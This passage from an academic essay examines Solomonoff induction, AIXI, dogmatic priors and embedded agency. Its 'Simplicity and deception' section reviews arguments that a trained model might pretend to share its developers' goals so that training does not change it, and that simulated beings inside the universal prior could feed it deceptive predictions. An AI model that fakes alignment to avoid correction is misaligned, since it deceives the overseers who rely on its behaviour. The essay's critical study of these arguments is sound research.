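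Rathmanner and Hutter propose that a machine is natural if it has a short interpreter on an agreed reference machine, but no reference machine has been agreed on. They write that choosing the most natural machine for this role would be "obviously a circular endeavor", and they suspect that the problem has no philosophical solution. They think the problem matters little in practice because they assume that intuitively natural machines all have short interpreters for one another.

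In a 2010 paper, Müller tried to do without any agreement on which machine to use. He observed that contrived machines are hard to imitate. In his example, imitation takes one bit in one direction and a million in the other. He imagined a random walk among universal machines. At each step, the current machine receives one random bit, and from then on it responds to further input exactly as some other machine would. If that other machine is universal, the walk moves to it and continues from there. If the walk spent a stable share of its time at each machine in the long run, wherever it started, that share could measure how natural the machine is.

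He proved that no such stable shares exist for the set of all universal machines. His proof constructs an endless chain of machines in which the walk passes from the first to the second with probability 1/2, from the second to the third with probability 3/4, then 7/8, and so on. The product of these probabilities is about 0.29, so a walk that starts at the first machine has about a 29% chance of following the chain for ever and never returning.

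Some smaller sets of machines do have stable shares, but then one has to choose a set. Any computable renaming of the outputs turns one suitable set into another equally suitable one. Müller's example is describing a gas by listing its particles' velocities before their positions instead of after. Flipping every bit after the tenth is also a renaming, and it turns "all zeros" into "ten zeros, then ones". If a set contains the renamed version of each of its machines, his method gives eleven zeros exactly the same probability as ten zeros and a one.

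He concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. His theorems apply only to his own method, but other methods would probably fail too, because they would require some reason for preferring one naming to the other.

Some researchers pick an arbitrary machine. *Law without law* (2017), which connects algorithmic probability with physics, cites the invariance inequalities as the usual motivation for doing so. An arbitrary choice may be harmless in a theory about very long sequences, but it is a more serious gap in an answer to the problem of the priors, because the choice of machine determines the prior.

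### Putnam's diagonal argument

Even after everyone has agreed on a machine, nobody can compute the predictions. The underlying argument comes from Hilary Putnam, who published it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's project of an inductive logic. Take any computable predictor and build a sequence as follows:

1. Compute the probability the predictor gives to the first bit being 1. If it is below one half, write 1. Otherwise write 0.
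2. Feed that bit to the predictor, compute its probability for the next bit, and apply the same rule.
3. Continue for ever.

The predictor gives each bit of the sequence a probability of at most 1/2, so its log loss is at least one bit per step. The sequence is computable, because a program can generate it using a copy of the predictor and a few extra lines of code. A rival that runs this program has no loss, so the predictor's regret relative to the rival grows without limit.

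Laplace's rule shows how simple the sequence can be. The rule first gives 1 a probability of one half, so the first bit is 0. It then gives 1 a probability of one third, so the second bit is 1. The counts are now equal, so the probability returns to one half and the third bit is 0. The sequence continues to alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and Laplace's rule never learns the pattern. Someone could add alternation to the predictor's hypotheses, but the predictor would still be computable, so the same procedure would produce another sequence that defeats it.

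No predictor, then, can both be computable and learn every computable pattern. Solomonoff's predictor does learn every computable pattern, so it can't be computable.

### Programs that may never answer

Solomonoff's theory includes a partial way around this, which Leonid Levin made rigorous around 1970. Putnam's argument rules out a computable predictor that learns every computable pattern. It follows that no computer can list exactly those predictors that always give an answer, because mixing everything on such a list would produce a predictor of that kind. But a computer can list all programs, including those that get stuck. Including these in the mixture gives a semi-measure, in which the probabilities of 0 and 1 may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the chance that no further bit comes.

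A computer can approximate M(x) from below. It runs all programs side by side and adds 2⁻ᴸ to a running total whenever a program of L bits has printed x. The total never falls and converges to M(x). The mixture of all semi-measures that a computer can approximate this way is itself one of them, whereas a mixture of all computable predictors is not computable. At first sight, then, a predictor could meet weaker versions of both of Putnam's requirements.

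A forecast is a ratio, M(x1)/M(x). The estimates of M(x1) and M(x) both rise at unknown rates, so the estimate of the ratio can go up or down. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no algorithm can approximate these forecasts from below, and that they are only limit-computable.

Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof, first published in 2019. Suppose a program could approximate the forecasts from below. It could then check longer and longer runs of 1s until it confirmed that the forecast for another 1 exceeds one half. This must happen eventually, because "all 1s" is a computable pattern. If we then add a 0, start a new run of 1s, and repeat this for ever, the resulting sequence is computable. But the forecast for a 1 exceeds one half before each of the infinitely many 0s, which contradicts the convergence theorem.

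Leike and Hutter compare limit-computation to an "anytime algorithm". One can stop the program at any time, and its current answer will be close to the correct one if it has run long enough, but nobody knows how long that is. They hold that an ideal must be at least limit-computable to be useful, and Solomonoff's predictor barely meets this requirement.

That may be too generous. A person who has to make a forecast must decide when to stop the calculation. Sterkenburg argues that if she stops according to a computable rule, her whole method is computable and Putnam's argument applies to it. If the rule isn't computable, she can no longer carry out the method. He also asks why someone willing to accept an incomputable predictor should bother with semi-measures. A plain mixture of all computable probability distributions is no less computable in practice, and its probabilities add up to 1.

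### The gold standard and the game of chess

Defenders reply that an ideal can be useful even if nobody can carry it out. Rathmanner and Hutter point to chess, where searching every continuation to the end of the game would give perfect play. No computer will ever complete that search, yet Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by searching much smaller trees. They argue that an infeasible computation differs little in practice from an impossible one. Blaine's comparison with Shannon's chess paper has the same purpose.

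This is partly right, since Solomonoff's formula does specify exactly what to do with unlimited resources once someone has fixed the machine. But as gjm replied on LessWrong, perfect chess is a finite computation, whereas Solomonoff induction needs, in Blaine's words, "a hypercomputer that can solve the halting problem", meaning one that can tell whether any given program will ever finish. No amount of time or memory gives an ordinary computer that ability. Blaine concedes that the method "isn't easily approximated the way that chess is".

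Rathmanner and Hutter also mention Rubik's cube, which can be solved from any position in at most 20 moves. A competitor who takes 50 moves therefore knows that she used at least 30 more than she needed. In general, nobody can measure how far a forecast is from Solomonoff's in this way, because nobody can tell when the approximations to Solomonoff's forecast have come close.

Approximations also add their own assumptions. Levin complexity, one computable substitute, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Blaine objects that ordinary computers probably need exponentially long to simulate a quantum computer. For a quantum computer with a million quantum bits, the logarithm would add a penalty of about a million bits. Someone who adopted this measure would therefore start out almost certain that no such computer exists.

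Sterkenburg goes further and argues that *any* computable method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction. One can design a universal machine on which the method is the only program that runs within chosen limits on length and time. Relaxing the limits would add the other programs and approach that machine's Solomonoff prior in the usual way. Even the rule that Yudkowsky's creatures follow would qualify. So the advice to approximate Solomonoff induction excludes no computable method until someone argues for a particular machine, and Sterkenburg writes that such arguments "look suspiciously like arguments for particular inductive biases".

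### Convergence or computability

Defenders of Solomonoff induction usually answer the objection that the choice of machine is arbitrary by saying that all Solomonoff priors converge. Neth noticed that this reply conflicts with the standard reply to the objection that the priors are incomputable, which is that people can use computable approximations, because the approximations need not converge.

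His argument goes back to Putnam's. An approximation that people can use is a computable probability distribution, so it gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Another approximation may give that sequence a positive probability and give probability zero to a different one. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem no longer applies, because it requires the two approximations to agree about what has probability zero.

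In a simple example adapted from Neth, one predictor gives every bit a probability of one half whatever came before, and another divides its starting weight equally between "fair coin" and "all zeros". After twenty zeros, the second predictor gives another 0 a probability above 99.9999%, while the first still gives it 50%. In 2018, Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart published a theorem that generalizes this. If one prior gives a positive probability to something that another rules out, it must also give a positive probability to the two priors moving towards maximal disagreement as they are updated on the same evidence.

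Defenders could accept only approximations that agree about what has probability zero, but that would build in the kind of assumption about the world that the Solomonoff prior was meant to avoid. Each approximation rules out at least one computable sequence, so approximations that agree would all rule out that sequence before any data arrive.

Neth considers a defender who says that her real probabilities are Solomonoff's and that the approximations are only tools for calculating and reporting them. He grants that this would escape the dilemma if she could have such probabilities, but he doubts that a physical being can represent and act on an uncomputable prior. She might instead promise to spend more computing time as the data come in, so that her forecasts keep approaching the ideal. But if a computer can follow her schedule, the schedule and the forecasts together form a computable predictor,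 and Putnam's procedure will produce a sequence that it never learns to predict.

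## Evidence from ideal agents and neural networks

The convergence theorems and regret bounds apply to a predictor that observes a sequence without affecting it. In Hume's example of bread, however, a prediction can affect what a person observes. Someone who expects a loaf to poison her won't eat it, so she never learns that it would have nourished her. Hutter extended Solomonoff's method to agents that act on their predictions, but much of the guarantee does not hold for these agents.

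### AIXI

Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, takes turns with an environment. It sends an action and receives an observation together with a reward, which is a number. A hypothesis is now a program that reads the actions and outputs the observations and rewards. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives each such program p the same weight as before, 2⁻ᴸ⁽ᵖ⁾. Call a rule that picks an action for every possible history a policy, π. AIXI follows the policy that maximises

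the sum, over every program p that fits the history so far, of 2⁻ᴸ⁽ᵖ⁾ × V(π, p)

where V(π, p) is the total reward that π would collect from environment p between now and the end of the agent's lifetime. In other words, AIXI works out how every possible plan would turn out in every environment it hasn't ruled out, and picks the plan with the highest expected reward.

In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter proposed the same sum, taken before any history, as a measure of intelligence. An agent's score is its expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. AIXI gets the top score by definition. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that no other agent has a higher expected reward under this prior, although AIXI doesn't collect the most reward in every environment.

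Hutter's main claim in 2003 was stronger. He expected AIXI to be "universally optimal", meaning that no other program could learn to solve problems significantly faster. But he also gave two examples that show why nobody could prove this by copying the error bound for prediction.

In one example, the agent's first action determines all its later rewards. Two environments are possible, and both have short programs. In one, action 1 leads to the maximum reward for ever and action 0 to no reward for ever. The other swaps these outcomes. Whichever action the agent takes first, it gets no reward for ever in one of the two environments, and it learns which one it is in too late to change the outcome.

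The other example is like guessing a password of 20 random bits. A predictor that watches someone enter the password repeatedly makes at most a few dozen serious errors, because a program not much longer than 20 bits generates everything the predictor sees. An agent that has to guess the password learns only that its latest guess was wrong, and in the worst case it fails 1,048,575 times. The limit on errors grows linearly with the program's length for the predictor and exponentially for the agent.

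### A prior that prevents exploration

AIXI learns to predict the results of its own actions, but it need not learn what would have happened if it had acted differently. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, used this gap to build a prior under which AIXI follows almost any rule of behaviour, however foolish, and never tests the alternatives.

They start with any computable policy, which they call a dogma, and any Solomonoff mixture over environments. Then they add one more environment, "hell". It behaves exactly as the mixture predicts for as long as the agent obeys the dogma, and after the first disobedience it pays no reward ever again. The new prior is

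½ × hell + (ε/2) × the original mixture

where ε is a small number. With ε = 0.01, the odds on hell are 100 to 1. Obedience never changes them, because the two hypotheses make identical predictions for an obedient agent. If future reward is on a scale from 0 to 1, disobeying is worth at most 1/101, since the agent gets nothing in hell. So AIXI obeys as long as it expects obedience to bring more than 0.01.

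In one of their examples, the agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, and the dogma gets only every third bit right. AIXI obeys it and does worse than someone tossing a coin. (An agent that cares only about its next reward escapes, being "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it".)

Ashley needed an outrageous machine to keep her predictor wrong for even a few months, but here a tiny change to the prior is enough. By dominance, the new mixture's total log loss is at most log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, higher than the original's when both predict the same history. It therefore predicts almost as well, but an agent that acts on it may never recover.

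This also weakens the idea that natural machines are those with short interpreters for one another. The bad machine can imitate the good one with 7 extra bits, and the interpreter in the other direction is short whenever the dogma is simple, and "do nothing" is very simple. Leike and Hutter say people should regard such machines as unnatural, but have no test that would exclude them.

The same construction makes the Legg–Hutter measure depend on the machine. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score close to the minimum on a version of the measure based on a different machine, and a policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum on a suitably chosen version. Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But every policy is Pareto optimal, because for any policy and any rival, some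 environment rewards the policy and punishes the rival. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory, dependent on the choice of machine. A decade later, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as a theoretical gold standard but repeats the warning about dogmatic priors.

One remedy is to make the agent explore more than its own expectations justify. Tor Lattimore designed such an agent in 2013. Its average performance converges to the best possible from its current situation, whatever the reference machine. But that situation may be an inescapable trap that the agent entered while exploring, and the guarantee only means that it will soon do as well as anyone could there. Extra exploration is therefore a good idea only in worlds where agents can recover from mistakes, and no prior can settle whether ours is one. So the guarantee of good predictions doesn't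 extend to good actions under the same conditions.

### A reasoner inside the world

Near the end of the Arbital dialogue, Ashley complains that Solomonoff induction puts her behind "a hard, Cartesian wall that occasionally hands me observations". She thinks of herself as part of the physical universe. If she drinks wine and her mood changes, she can infer that her moods depend on something alcohol can affect. She doubts that the formalism can represent this thought, and wonders whether an agent built on it would foresee that dropping an anvil on its head would end its observations.

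Blaine replies that if thinking of oneself as part of the universe improves predictions, programs that do this will quickly gain weight. This is a fair answer about the wine, because Ashley can drink it many times and compare the results, but it is less reassuring about the anvil, which doesn't allow repeated trials.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, describes the wider problem. A real agent has to model the world with something that fits inside the world, and to reason about itself as a physical system whose parts can change. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a video game player who affects the game only by pressing buttons and doesn't think the game is simulating him.

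The most obvious repair is to let Solomonoff's method predict the agent's own actions along with its observations. But AIXI's actions are harder to compute than any hypothesis in the mixture, so the history no longer comes from a source that the mixture includes, and the usual convergence theorem doesn't apply.

Wyeth and Hutter consider a very simple world in which each observation repeats the agent's last action. They show that for some sequences of actions, the predictor never becomes reliably confident that the next observation will be a copy. The regret bound permits this because it limits only the total loss, so good predictions of the actions can offset bad predictions of the copies.

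This problem affects induction even without agents. Solomonoff induction can fail to learn a pattern as simple as "every second bit copies the one before" if the other bits come from an incomputable source. Dividing by M(x0) + M(x1), as the Arbital version does, solves the problem for patterns without randomness, but whether it does so for random patterns is an open question. Wyeth and Hutter also point out that their proof lets an adversary pick the actions, and they don't know whether the agent would choose such a sequence itself.

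They prefer a different repair, which Benja Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor published in 2015. It adds hypotheses that can consult a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will output, including programs that consult the device. When any definite answer would make itself false, the oracle answers at random. Suppose that a program is written to output the opposite of the predictor's forecast, as in Putnam's argument. With a reflective oracle, the program behaves like a coin toss, so a forecast of one half is correct.

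In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) use reflective oracles to construct a class of strategies. The class includes every computable strategy and also the best strategies for players who are uncertain which members of the class they face. Ideal reasoners can therefore have consistent beliefs about one another, which earlier impossibility results had suggested was very hard to achieve. The strategies are limit-computable, so the difficulty of knowing when to stop the calculation remains. There are also many reflective oracles and no agreement on which to use, so the choice of oracle is arbitrary in the same way as the choice of reference machine.

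In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) asks how an agent of this kind should act. He imagines a robot cleaning up a nuclear disaster site, where the radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI plans its actions but doesn't predict them, so it would keep going back into those rooms, planning each time to behave properly. An agent that also predicts its own actions can learn to stay out.

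But predicting its own actions can also keep an agent from acting well. In another of Wyeth's examples, an excellent swimmer wants to reach a second island but stays where it is, because it isn't certain that it would choose to swim once in the water. Wyeth offered a theorem that an agent with enough trust in itself acts almost optimally, but later marked the proof as broken and wrote that he no longer thinks the theorem is true as stated. So the complaint that the ideal reasoner can't be among its own hypotheses now has a respectable answer, but there is no settled account of how such a reasoner should act.

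### Simplicity and deception

Paul Christiano, in *What Does the Universal Prior Actually Look Like?* (2016), and Mark Xu, in *The Solomonoff Prior Is Malign* (2020), argued that intelligent beings simulated by some of the programs in Solomonoff's sum could corrupt its predictions. A short program can simulate a universe with simple laws in which such beings evolve. They might realise that people elsewhere use the Solomonoff prior for important decisions, and make their program's output match those people's data until a false prediction would serve their purposes. A hypothesis that models the data directly has to specify both the laws of physics and where in the universe the data come from, which might take more bits than a program whose inhabitants work out for themselves which data to imitate. The regret bound is a partial reply because it limits the total damage to the predictions, but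 one false prediction might be enough if someone acts on it irreversibly. Nobody can check whether the deceptive programs are shorter, so the argument establishes little more than a possibility.

People have made a similar argument about neural networks, which they can at least build and examine. The fear is that training will produce a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals. Evan Hubinger gave a version based on simplicity in *How Likely Is Deceptive Alignment?* (2022). Its premises are roughly these:

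1. Several kinds of model would score well in training. One kind has the goals its developers intended. Another has some other long-term goal, understands that it is in training, and behaves well so that nobody will change it.
2. Among models that score equally well, training favours the simplest.
3. The intended goal is complicated, and an honest model has to represent it or at least a way of finding it. A pretender can have any long-term goal, including the simplest one available.

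It would follow that training favours a pretender. Joe Carlsmith examined this argument at length in *Scheming AIs* (2023), along with a looser one that a great many goals would give a model a reason to pretend and relatively few would not. He put the chance of pretending at about 25% for goal-directed models that understand their situation and are trained by ordinary methods. He found the argument from simplicity fairly weak, because a model that already understands what people want needs only a few extra bits to point to it, so the pretender may be only very slightly simpler.

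In *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope observed that the same counting argument would prove that neural networks can't generalise. For example, a function that turns seven bits into one has 128 possible inputs. If training shows a network half of them, 2⁶⁴ functions fit the training data perfectly, but only one is right about all the remaining inputs. Counting functions would therefore lead us to expect networks to fail on new data, yet they often succeed. Belrose and Pope also denied that a network has a separate slot for a goal, which training fills with one of the many goals that would fit.

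Hubinger replied that they should instead have counted programs, or settings of a network's parameters, and that many more of these produce a simple function than a complicated one. This is the padding argument that Rathmanner and Hutter gave for Occam's razor. It explains how counting can be compatible with generalisation. But if the count depends on how many parameter settings produce each kind of model, we can no longer infer much from the number of possible goals, and we still need evidence that pretenders take up more of the parameter space.

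The third premise needs something like the Solomonoff prior because it compares the lengths of descriptions, so it also depends on the language used. The pretender's goal may be 20 bits shorter in one language and 20 bits longer in another, and the relevant language is determined by what a particular network architecture can easily represent. The invariance theorem doesn't settle differences this small, because it allows description lengths to vary between languages by a constant that can be larger than 20 bits.

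The second premise depends on facts about gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters in small steps to reduce its errors. Gradient descent does not draw programs at random. It might reach an honest model early and stay near it, because the adjustments become small once the model scores well. The Solomonoff prior also ignores running time, whereas a network has limited computation for each output, and pretending uses some of it.

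Wyeth draws a comparison with grue in the discussion under *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, an essay he published in March 2026. He asks why we should expect a network's objectives to change with the date if it generalises well enough to keep its abilities. This argument works well against the idea that a network's goal would switch for no reason, but less well against the idea that the network is pretending, because then its goal stays the same and its behaviour changes when pretending stops being useful.

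### Experiments on neural networks

In *Deep Neural Networks Have an Inbuilt Occam's Razor* (*Nature Communications*, 2025), Chris Mingard and colleagues measured how strongly networks favour simple functions. They too used functions that map seven bits to one. Each function can be written as a string of 128 output bits, so there are 2¹²⁸ of them, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. They repeatedly set a network's parameters at random and recorded which function it computed. They measured each function's complexity with the Lempel–Ziv method, which scans the string and counts the new patterns.

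The researchers kept finding simple functions when they sampled, and a function's frequency fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose. That was enough to cancel the exponential growth in the number of functions. If all functions were equally likely, the researchers could have sampled for the age of the universe with little chance of finding a particular one. They then used Bayes's rule to combine these frequencies with how well the functions fitted the training data, and accurately predicted which functions networks would learn by gradient descent.

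This is good evidence for Hubinger's point about what to count. These small networks are biased toward simple functions before training starts, and gradient descent largely preserves that bias. The result is much weaker evidence about deception, because a function from seven bits to one has no goals and no knowledge that it is in training.

The experiment also shows that the networks' preference for simple functions depends on their design. When the researchers drew the initial parameters from a wider distribution, small changes in the input caused large changes in the output. The preference weakened, and the networks became worse at learning simple targets.

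Lempel–Ziv complexity is also different from program length. For strings of only 128 bits, the constant in the invariance theorem can easily be larger than the whole string, so "the shortest program" means little without a specified programming language. Networks also have trouble with some functions that are trivial to program. The parity function, which outputs 1 if the input contains an odd number of 1s, takes one line of code. Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin showed in *Why Are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) that transformers, the networks behind most language models, struggle to learn it on long inputs. Changing any single bit changes the answer, and even if a transformer's parameters compute parity correctly, small changes to them cause errors. A preference for functions that don't react to every bit of the input is therefore different from a preference for short programs.

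Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to supply the missing preference through the training data. They ran random programs on a small universal machine and trained several kinds of network, including transformers, to predict the output. With unlimited data of this sort, a perfect learner would arrive at Solomonoff's predictor for that machine. Larger networks came closer to this predictor, and training on random programs also gave networks some skill at predicting sequences from other sources. But the researchers had to choose the machine and cut off programs that ran too long, so the networks learned to predict data that reflected those choices.

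Sterkenburg doubts that any of this brings us closer to a universal method. He argues that every learning algorithm needs restrictive assumptions, and that a network's preference for simple functions is one inductive bias among others. It may be an excellent bias, but calling it an approximation to Solomonoff induction doesn't explain why it works well, since by his earlier argument any computable method would count as such an approximation.

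In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (2024), Micah Goldblum and colleagues make the case for a more general bias, toward simplicity. They found that networks designed for images could compress data from unrelated fields, and that even language models with random parameters were more likely to generate simple sequences. They argue that real data are mostly simple too, so the same bias can serve for a very wide range of problems. This may well be why a few architectures now do so many jobs. But the evidence that real data are mostly simple comes from data collected so far, so Hume's question applies to that claim too.
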